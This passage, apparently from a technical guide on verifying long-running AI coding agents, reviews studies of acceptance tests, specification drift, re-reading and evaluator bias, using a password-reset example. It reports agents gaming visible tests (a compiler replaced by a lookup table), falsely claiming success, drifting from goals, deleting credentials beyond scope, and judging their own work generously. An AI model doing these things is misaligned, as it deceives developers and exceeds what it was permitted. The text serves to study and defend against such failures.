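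None of the specification's three rules concerns strangers, so rereading it would not reveal this leak. Security engineers have long known the problem as user enumeration, and the requester could have copied a criterion for it from a security checklist, but was thinking about users who forget their passwords rather than attackers. Coverage therefore depends on who writes the criteria and what they consult, as well as when they write them.

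Adding a criterion about the leak might not be enough to stop it, because a criterion can itself be faulty:

| Fault | Example for the request form | What happens at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nothing about unknown addresses | The gate passes the leak |
| Vague | "The reply reveals no sensitive information" | The verdict depends on whether the evaluator considers the existence of an account sensitive |
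| Impossible to run | "The live website gives the same reply to known and unknown addresses", when the agent can't reach the live website | Nobody can collect the evidence |
| Too weak | "Both kinds of address get the same message" | The gate passes a form that replies a second later for known addresses, because it sends the email first |
| Wrong | "The message reads 'Check your inbox'" | The gate rejects a safe form with different wording |

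The first four faults can let a defect through. A wrong criterion instead makes the agent repair code that already works, and the calculation leaves out this wasted effort.

A criterion can also be sound while its test is too weak. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) cites a study of commit histories in which coding agents added mocks more often than human programmers did. A mock is a simple stand-in for a real component, such as a database. Tests that use mocks are easier to write but check less of the real behaviour. For example, a password reset might work on a mock database where every address belongs to exactly one account, but change the wrong account's password on the real database because two old accounts share an address. Hartman's framework, Consort, runs its tests on disposable copies of a realistic database to expose such faults. He presents its effect on code quality as a hypothesis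 he has not yet tested.

### Acceptance tests that reject good work

Even carefully reviewed tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. To create the set, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept those without obvious faults.

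OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so correct solutions without that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that was missing from the description. For one such problem, the tests covered three bugs that the original programmers had fixed in a single change, but the description covered only one of them.

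OpenAI audited the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are likely to be overrepresented among them, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. If the other 362 problems had no faults at all, the share would be about 16%. The selection also made weak tests hard to find, because a problem whose test accepts bad solutions is easier to pass and so less likely to be audited.

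OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks that it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for deeper review. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27% of all public tasks). In a separate review, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth.

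The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An agent asked to review acceptance criteria may therefore miss what they fail to check.

Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions, and not as acceptance criteria for an agent. The benchmark makers later paired them with a description. Criteria written before the code exists are probably less likely to depend on one implementation, though Agarwal and colleagues found implementation details in most specifications. A developer can check for this dependence by imagining a quite different solution and asking whether it would pass.

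When a strong model passes a faulty test, the fault may stay hidden, because someone who sees only the pass has no reason to suspect the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's history.

### Visible and hidden tests in long coding tasks

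Tests that accept defective work are harder to notice, but researchers can expose them by hiding a second set of tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. The agents received a specification and a set of visible tests, each for a single feature. The hidden tests combined features but required only what was in the specification. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

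Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it was over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in solution size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may do better.

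Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term for exploiting a flawed measure of success, but they found few deliberate exploits. In the most extreme case, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler but instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the harness selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

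More often, features that worked individually failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Some gap between visible and hidden test results would appear even if an agent never exploited a test. For example, if each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a test that needs three features passes 86% of the time.

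A developer might respond by showing the agent tests that combine features. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap for one database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points and several others barely changed. They suggest that more tests help when the agent can do the work but has not been told to, and may hurt when the work is too difficult. The calculation above assumes that the agent can repair every failure the gate detects, which may not be true on the hardest tasks.

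Giving an agent more time to work toward the same criterion can widen the gap between meeting it and succeeding in real use. In an earlier experiment that Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels. In 73.8% of cases, the new kernel was faster on its own but failed or brought no improvement in a larger program that trained a model. The gap between success on the visible measure and success in real use grew from 26 percentage points after ten steps to 58 after a hundred.

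A large test suite can omit an entire kind of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed all of the more than 900 widely used test programs that its developers ran. It passed 83.3% of the hidden tests written by Zhao and colleagues, and nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected. For example, it accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two. The developers' suite checked only that valid programs ran correctly, so it did not test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

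Developers can apply this lesson to almost any list of criteria by asking what the software must refuse. Someone who asked this about the password reset would have had to consider addresses without accounts, and might then have noticed the leak.

### A hidden condition in a copy of SQLite

A developer who publishes as kiankyars (2026) had Claude, Codex and Gemini build an engine like SQLite, a widely used database program. The engine had about 19,000 lines of code and passed all 282 of its tests, which AI had also written. The developer had not run SQLite's official tests, certain that the engine would fail them. Passing the 282 tests therefore did not show that the engine could answer the queries that SQLite answers.

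After a discussion of the project on Hacker News, the developer made this condition explicit by adding SQLLogicTest, a collection of queries with known answers. The engine passed 64 queries. Most of its failures in a file of more than 1,000 queries came from query language features it didn't support, such as queries inside other queries, and the 282 tests hadn't revealed these gaps.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, later set its agents a similar task with a much fuller specification. They had to rebuild SQLite from its documentation, without its source code or internet access, and Cursor scored them on hidden tests. Cursor reports that its new system with Grok 4.5 passed 80% of the tests in four hours, and according to The Decoder, every configuration of that system reached 100%.

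The full documentation probably helped, but Cursor also used different models and a more elaborate harness, so we can't tell how much by comparing the two projects. Detailed documentation wasn't enough by itself, since Cursor had to halt its older system within two hours on the same task.

### Criteria that people discover by looking at results

In these cases, someone could have found the missing criteria by reading the specification, the documentation or a checklist more carefully. Closer reading doesn't help when the requester hasn't decided what they want yet, or recognizes a bad result only when they see it.

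The idea that people discover criteria by grading results comes mainly from a study of nine practitioners, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Participants could write their own criteria for a language model's answers or edit suggestions from GPT-4, and they graded answers as good or bad. In the standard task, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them.

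In a study by Shankar and colleagues, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require this of only most names. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" (which is different from an agent drifting away from its specification). They conclude that people can't completely determine the criteria before judging some outputs.

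A study of nine people who used the tool for up to 40 minutes is too small and short to establish such a general claim. Eight of them also said that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, so a list written in advance gave them a good start. The two who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have discovered that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. An agent that adds "within 24 hours" to the criterion "ends all existing sessions" is lowering the standard to what it can do.

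Shankar and colleagues also measured what share of bad outputs a set of criteria caught. Two of the researchers graded 100 product descriptions written by a model and judged 49 to be bad. Checks based on four criteria the researchers had chosen caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Each set of checks also rejected 39% of the good descriptions. In a second test, on information extracted from medical conversations, each set caught only a third of the bad outputs. Shankar and colleagues call the share of bad outputs caught "coverage", but in the terms used here it is coverage multiplied by detection.

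There still seems to be no controlled test of criteria drift in long agent tasks. Researchers could have people write criteria before and after seeing an agent's work, then count the failures each list covers. The closest later evidence is an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions from ordinary use, cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Developers in those sessions rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests along the way. This is consistent with criteria drift, though some developers may have left out details they already knew.

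Sometimes the requester hasn't made a decision. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), an agent interviewed a customer about a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries. The agent asked whether the queries had to be read-only, meaning unable to change the data, and the customer had not decided. Later it asked whether to block queries that weren't read-only in the meantime, and the customer had not decided that either. The agent left both questions open and did not treat the lack of a decision as permission.

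A gate needs a separate verdict for open questions, because neither "pass" nor "fail" would describe them accurately. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a system in which an agent specifies only what it knows and leaves anything it would have to guess until it reaches the part of the product that needs it. The system's developers considered having the agent refuse to write code that depends on an open question, but they did not build this. Without such a rule, an agent may build several milestones on a guess before anyone answers the question.

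### What developers complain about

Logs of real sessions give some idea of how many everyday failures a criterion could have described. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A language model classified the episodes, and people checked samples. An episode can belong to several classes, so the shares total more than 100%. The study did not examine acceptance criteria, so the last column is an inference from its descriptions.

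| Failure | Share of episodes | Example | What a criterion could have stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule the developer had stated | 38.3% | Expanding a minimal database change into a full migration | The rule itself |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Building infinite scroll instead of separate pages | The intended behaviour, if the developer had thought to specify it |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Claiming that a deployment had succeeded | Every claim of success needs evidence |
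| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Breaking the build or an earlier feature | The build and all earlier tests pass; other errors need criteria of their own |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Treating a build failure in one file as a cache problem | The original error no longer occurs |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changing code in response to a question | Which files may change, if any |
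| Running commands incorrectly | 2.9% | Using a wrong path | The command ran on the intended target |

A criterion could apparently have described most of these failures, and several of the criteria would be the same for any job. In the largest class, the developer had already stated the rule. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of those episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. A gate could add a check that the agent had followed the rule.

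Some of these rules concern how the agent works, such as marking a task done only after the developer approves it. Testing the finished program can't show whether the agent followed such a rule, so the gate would have to examine a record of the agent's actions. Other rules limit what the agent may change, and a gate can check those by inspecting the files. In Ma and colleagues' harness, each subtask has such limits, and the auditor reports tampering or forbidden deletions separately from whether the work is complete.

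Misread requests are harder to anticipate. In 44% of these episodes, the developer had left out something important. Having the developer approve the criteria before work begins can still help. A developer who wanted separate pages of results would probably object to the criterion "more results load as the user scrolls".

The study probably overstates how useful criteria are, because it includes only failures that developers noticed and mentioned. It would have missed the leak in the password reset until someone discovered it. The sessions were also mostly short, with a median of three user messages in code editors and five in command-line tools, so they may not represent runs that last many hours. The causes are uncertain too, since two experts agreed on them in only 65% of a sample and the model could not determine a cause in 27% of all episodes.

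Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but broken rules and false reports made up a growing share of their objections. If this continues, checks for stated rules and for evidence of success will cover a larger share of the failures that developers notice.

### What to list and what to explore

Before work starts, a developer can list criteria for several kinds of failure:

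- **Broken rules.** Each of the requester's rules needs at least one criterion, with tests at its limits and in combination with related features. Such a test would combine "send again" with the one-hour expiry.
- **Damage to existing work.** The build and earlier tests must pass, and files outside the task must stay unchanged.
- **Input that the software should refuse.** Examples are an expired token or an invalid program.
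- **Known hazards.** Security checklists and records of earlier failures would have supplied the criterion about user enumeration.

Other failures call for exploratory checking, in which a person or an agent uses the product without a fixed script and investigates anything odd. It suits combinations nobody thought to test, behaviour with messy real data, matters of taste, and decisions the requester can make only after seeing a result. The checker needs an aim but no list of expected results. For example, someone given twenty minutes to "learn something about another person's account" would probably enter a few unknown addresses in the reset form and find the leak.

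A commenter on the 19,000-line database engine reported that joining a missing value to the word "hello" returned "NULLhello", a mistake that none of the 282 tests had caught. In SQL, the result should be a missing value.

The results of exploratory checks vary with who does them, so they make a poor pass condition for every milestone. The checks are most useful when someone can first try the product, and before a decision that would be hard to reverse. The requester decides whether each odd result is a failure. If it is, the developer writes a criterion for it that can be used at every later gate.

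Exploration also gives a rough estimate of coverage. Suppose a run's gates and exploratory checks together find 20 failures, 5 of which violated no criterion. Coverage was then probably below 75%, since the failures nobody found are likely to be ones nobody anticipated. If the gates caught 14 of the other 15, detection was about 93%, and the developer would gain more by looking for missing criteria than by improving the tests.

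## Does re-reading the specification catch drift?

The password reset leaked email addresses because the requester never thought about strangers. Gates can also miss rules that the requester did write down. Suppose the agent turns the three rules into a plan with criteria for single use and expiry, but none for ending existing sessions. Every milestone passes, and someone who has stolen a user's phone stays logged in after the reset. Stronger tests wouldn't help, because they would still test only the plan's criteria. Anyone who reread the specification would quickly see that the plan had left out a rule.

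Re-reading is therefore an obvious remedy, and it costs very little. How well it works depends on why the agent departed from the specification.

### How an agent drifts

In this example, the agent lost a rule when it turned the specification into a plan. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, reports that the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or sections once specifications grew past a few pages. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied 20 documents from their own projects, each checked by a separate reviewer agent. Among its most serious findings, the reviewer reported eight times that a specification left out an approved decision, and three times that a plan had no step for one of the specification's criteria. Nobody verified that the reviewer was right, but these are easy mistakes to make.

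Compaction can remove a rule later in the run. *Lost in Context Compaction* describes a case in which an agent deleted ten emails when the user had asked only for suggestions. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so someone reading only the summary would have thought the agent was making good progress.

An agent can also lose track of the goal while dealing with an obstacle, even with every instruction in its context window. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, through actions that may be reasonable locally. Suppose a test of the reset page keeps failing because its token has expired. The agent could make every token last a day, see the test pass and move on.

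An agent may also do more than the user asked. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. In one, the user asked only for a database migration, and all four agents tested on it leaked production credentials. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

### Three ways to re-read

In the simplest procedure, the working agent rereads the specification at each gate and compares it with what it has built. This brings back into context any wording that the plan or a summary lost. But the context also contains the agent's reasons for taking shortcuts, so it may read the specification in a way that excuses the shortcuts.

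A fresh agent that receives only the specification and the result has none of those reasons. It hasn't seen the plan, so it can't mistake the plan for what the requester wanted. But it also doesn't know what the requester said during the run, and a finished program may not show how the original agent produced it.

In the third procedure, someone lists every clause of the specification and puts evidence beside each one, such as a test result, a screenshot or a log entry. A clause without evidence is then hard to overlook. To find unwanted additions, they also have to match every change to a clause.

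The procedures would probably cope differently with the four kinds of drift:

| Drift in the password reset | Working agent re-reads | Fresh agent compares | Clauses matched to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan has no step for ending sessions | Probably finds it | Finds it if it tries a second device | Finds it, because the clause has no evidence |
| A summary drops "do not touch the login code" | Finds it only if the file contains the instruction | The same, and it needs the earlier code for comparison | The same, with the list of changed files as evidence |
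| Tokens last a day because a test kept failing | May accept its own reason for the change | Finds it if it submits an old token | Finds it if the evidence comes from a test at the limit |
| The agent adds login by text message | May consider the addition helpful | May notice it if asked to look for extras | Finds it only by matching changes to clauses |

A fresh agent can also lose its independence when the main agent writes its prompt. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the main agent was supposed to send the reviewer only the document's location and stage. But in 39 of the 81 recorded prompts, the main agent added other text, such as claims that it had fixed earlier problems. Having the harness write the prompt would avoid this.

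### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) reported the first detailed measurements of drift in *Technical Report*. They had agents manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market, with a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of their investments. News articles and emails then pushed the agents toward a competing goal, in this case profit. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that an agent invested in line with its original goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

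When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if told to minimize emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 if told to maximize profit. All four drifted much less when the prompt told them to pursue only that goal and ignore the other. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but Arike and colleagues also investigated the causes of drift.

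The researchers used a harder version in which the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more the agents drifted. One explanation is that the original instruction was far back in the context window. To test this, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents drifted much less in nearly all cases. The researchers then kept the original messages to the agent but replaced its responses with random sentences, and drift increased with the number of these responses.

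Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy patterns from their earlier behaviour, and less because the instruction is far back in the context. They call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, re-reading the specification may often be too weak a remedy, because it brings the instruction closer but leaves all the earlier behaviour in the context window. Starting a fresh agent removes that behaviour.

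Newer models resist pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-market test with models from 2025, which hardly drifted in 30 rounds. When these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually seemed to identify the right goal after taking over but had trouble pursuing it. In a longer version of the test, most models invested new money correctly but kept stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought for the earlier goal. A coding agent that behaved this way would write correct new code and leave the old faults in place, but it would still pass a gate that only required it to restate the specification.

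In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 rounds. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to adopt the new goal, though it was in their context windows. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Sonnet mostly did too. Each test had about ten runs in an artificial setting, and results differed in a simulated emergency room, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in coding work. But they show that some models can have the correct instruction in context and still act on their history instead.

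*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on coding tasks. Violations of system prompt constraints tended to increase over time, particularly when comments in the code argued against a constraint. The agents violated constraints more readily when following them conflicted with security or privacy. The paper warns organizations against relying on an initial compliance check, which supports repeating the check at later gates.

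### Agents with the rules in front of them

The presence of an instruction can still make a large difference. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two prompts for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a block stating what the agent was authorized to do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 0.0% of the scenarios with this block and 17.1% without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the block and 15.8% without it. In one typical task, the agent was asked to tidy a folder and deleted the only copy of the production credentials along with the rubbish.

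The researchers chose these scenarios by hand and describe the differences as an upper bound. When they also varied four other features, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The harness mattered more; in their larger set of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing.

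Qu and colleagues varied whether a statement of scope was present from the start of a short task, so their results don't show what happens when an agent rereads the statement hours later. The results do make it plausible that restoring a statement lost to compaction would prevent some unwanted actions. Re-reading can't help if the requester never wrote the limits down.

Agents break many rules even when they have just received all of them. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of model and harness on 358 programming tasks, each with about eight constraints, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or leaving certain files alone. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but passed every check in only 19.0% of the tasks. The second measure is strict, since a task fails whether the agent omits one item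 from the final report or breaks an interface that other programs use.

Zhu and colleagues excluded very long changes, so their benchmark measures how well agents follow rules, not whether they drift over time. In their failure analysis, the most common label was that the agent had missed a constraint or given it low priority. Re-reading the specification should help with a missed constraint, but an agent that saw the rule and gave it low priority may well do so again.

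The failures also show what kind of evidence a gate needs. In a comparison of 14 combinations, agents met an average of 66.6% of the constraints on what they could change, 50.1% of those on how to work and 41.0% of those on reporting. Finished code rarely shows how the agent worked, so ANCHOR specifies for each constraint whether to check the code changes, the record of the agent's actions or the commit messages, much as in the third procedure.

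Matching clauses to evidence can still be falsely reassuring. The model that judged the less mechanical checks agreed with experienced engineers 89.4% of the time. The most common disagreements involved conditions that the evidence only partly covered, which the model tended to pass. A clause such as "a token works once and expires after one hour" is therefore safer split into two rows, each with its own evidence.

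### Thirty-one audits of one refactoring

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes what is probably the most intensive recorded use of re-reading. The program being changed was itself a coding agent for the editor VS Code, with 717,725 lines of code in 3,648 files. When a user closed the panel that displayed the AI's answer, the AI stopped working. Abenhaïm wanted the AI to continue, and the reopened panel to show the answer with no text missing or repeated. Much of the code relied on the panel staying open, and no existing tests covered the new behaviour.

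An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received the request in ordinary language and wrote a specification. Abenhaïm skimmed it. The work then went through four stages:

1. In 14 cycles, fresh sessions of the agent compared the specification with the existing code and corrected it about 85 times. The number of files to change grew from 110 to 160. The last cycle found nothing, and Abenhaïm froze the text.
2. The agent wrote the code in under two and a half hours. It had at first refused to start, because a partial change to so many connected files would have left the program broken.
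3. A separate session fixed the remaining compiler and test errors in less than an hour.
4. In 17 more cycles, fresh sessions compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two cycles in a row had found nothing.

The agent had corrected 201 defects before any human ran the program. That total includes an estimated 25 or so from five cycles whose records Abenhaïm lost. The new behaviour worked the first time, and Abenhaïm observed no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The change affected 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430.

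In this one case, an agent managed a very large change with no human reading the code, and fresh comparisons with the fixed specification kept finding discrepancies that earlier ones had missed. The first four verification cycles found 10, 12, 9 and 21 discrepancies. The fifteenth still found 10, after three cycles that had found four each. If all 116 discrepancies had been there from the start, the first cycle caught less than 9% of them. The true share may be higher, because some corrections probably introduced new faults. Still, a gate that compares the work with the specification only once could miss a great deal on a change of this size.

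The case had no control, so it can't show that the 31 audits caused the result. The same model might have succeeded with five audits, or with ordinary tests and no audits. No independent reviewer confirmed that the 201 findings were real defects, and the total includes ambiguities in the text. Abenhaïm, whose company distributes the agent, acknowledges most of these limits and has published the session logs.

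The frozen text was also the agent's own specification, not the original request. If the agent had misunderstood the request and Abenhaïm had missed this while skimming, all 17 verification cycles would have enforced the misunderstanding. A gate can catch that kind of drift only if its comparison includes the requester's own words.

### The missing experiment

No experiment that isolates re-reading has turned up, although one may exist. OpenAI does not report repeating its 25-hour run without the files that Codex could revisit. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes a closer test. When researchers removed only the store that held an agent's commitments, the agent abandoned its plan at almost every step. But task success in the experiment was zero, and the test concerned the agent's own plan, which may differ from what a requester asked for.

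Researchers could test re-reading directly by stopping the same agent at the same points in the same long tasks and varying what happens next. The agent would carry on in one version, review its work from memory in a second, and re-read the specification before reviewing its work in a third. In a fourth, a fresh agent would compare the work with the specification. Researchers would then use hidden tests for each clause to count the broken rules. The second version is needed because pausing to review might help even if the agent doesn't re-read the specification.

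### When the specification is out of date

Re-reading the specification helps only if the specification is right. Suppose the requester tells the agent mid-run that tokens should expire after 30 minutes, and the agent changes the code but nobody updates the specification. At the next gate, the agent rereads the file, finds the old one-hour expiry and changes the code back. A fresh agent would be even more likely to do this, since it never saw the requester's message.

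Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, measured how strongly agents follow an outdated file. They built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. The file asked for one convention, but the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might ask the agent to print messages when every module wrote them to a log. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then each added a feature to every project.

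The agents followed the stale file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%). Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. A single outdated line in the file can therefore spread into new code and damage code that was correct.

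Xu and Wu attribute this to how harnesses deliver text to the model. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. They did not test this explanation by delivering the same file both ways. If they are right, a specification that the agent opens with a file-reading tool may also carry less weight than one the harness inserts as an instruction.

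One sentence in the user's own instruction file reversed the behaviour. It told the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to report every inconsistency. With it, the agent followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and all the tests passed.

An instruction to trust existing code suits coding conventions but would be dangerous for a specification. If the code leaves a phone logged in after a password reset, the code is wrong, and the agent could use the instruction to excuse its own drift. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as "run the tests before you commit", from descriptions of the code, which an agent can check. A requester's rule should stand until the requester changes it, and the new version should go into the file before the next gate. When a description and the code disagree, the description is more likely to be out of date.

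The second half of the sentence is useful in both cases. With it, Codex reported conflicts in all 80 of its runs. A gate that requires such a report lets the requester say which text is wrong before the agent changes anything.

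## Who judges the gate, and what makes its verdict binding?

At the last gate of the password reset, the phone still showed the account page. The agent will fix that fault only if the judge marks it as a failure and something stops the agent from moving on anyway. The judge could be the agent that did the work, a separate evaluator, a fixed program such as a test suite, or a person.

### The agent that did the work

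Having the working agent judge its own work takes the least extra effort, since it already knows the code. Codex's Goals feature does this, although Codex must check evidence before it marks a goal complete. But Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can easily see that it is mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can determine quality, but agents also judged poorly on tasks with verifiable results.

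Written criteria don't remove the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still favoured their own output when they graded it against a rubric, especially when they recognized it as their own. On two benchmarks, the preference also grew with output length, which is a concern for agents that write thousands of lines.

### Tuning a separate evaluator

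Anthropic's developer gave the judging to a second agent. This helped, but the evaluator was also a language model and still tended to be generous. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. An evaluator like this might see the account page on the phone, reason that most people use one device, and pass the password reset. Anthropic's evaluator also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs.

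To tune the evaluator, the developer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable. For web designs, he also gave it examples with detailed score breakdowns, which kept its standards steadier from one round to the next. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

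The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. It was also little help with the music program's musical taste, because Claude can't hear.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the tuned evaluator was right, or how often it rejected good work. Prompting an evaluator to be sceptical can easily make it too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports systematic overcorrection when models judge whether code meets its requirements. A developer could guard against this by keeping a set of milestones already known to be good or bad and rerunning the evaluator on them after every change to its prompt.

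*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists eleven ways in which evaluation failed in real systems. Model judges gave too much credit for tidy names and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs, such as a component that subscribed to events and never unsubscribed. The paper also warns against asking for a score before the reasons, because the model then makes up reasons to fit the score.

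An evaluator's verdict can also depend on what someone tells it beforehand. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had correctly moved 21 files, but the prompt told the judge that an expert had found the work unsuccessful. The judge confirmed that all 21 files had moved, just as it had without the hint, but then marked the requirement unmet based on an interpretation it called "debatable". A false claim of success might sway a judge the other way, so it is risky to let the builder write the reviewer's prompt, as the main agent partly did in Abdo and Brom's workflow.

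*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an evaluator should grade signals recorded in external systems rather than the agent's account of its work. For the password reset, these would include the server's responses and what the phone displays.

### Review in a fresh session

When an agent reviews its work in the same session that produced it, all its reasons and compromises are still in context. A new session removes them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviewing in a new session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

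| Review | What the reviewer saw | Reported faults that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 score | p-value against the fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished piece | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | |
| Same session, one review | The whole history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh session with the request | The finished piece and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
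| Same session, second review | The whole history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The F1 score combines the two shares to its left, so a reviewer can't score well by reporting everything or almost nothing. Only the last comparison is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Someone who wants a second review should therefore probably run it in a fresh session. But the experiment doesn't establish that a fresh session beats a single review by the agent that did the work.

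An earlier version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later excluded one of the three runs of single same-session reviews because he could not confirm that its records were unedited model output. All three differences would be significant if that run were included. The fresh sessions also reviewed in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean, the language of the material, so even the remaining difference may not come entirely from the context.

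Every reviewer found fewer than three in ten of the planted errors. But the prompt asked for errors of any kind, which is harder than checking a list of testable criteria. Reviewers who saw the request scored lower on this open-ended task, but that doesn't justify hiding the specification from an evaluator, which can't check the requester's rules without it.

A different model might notice different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of the same 30 pieces. One fresh review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper outside model scored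 no higher than the original.

### What a fixed program can judge

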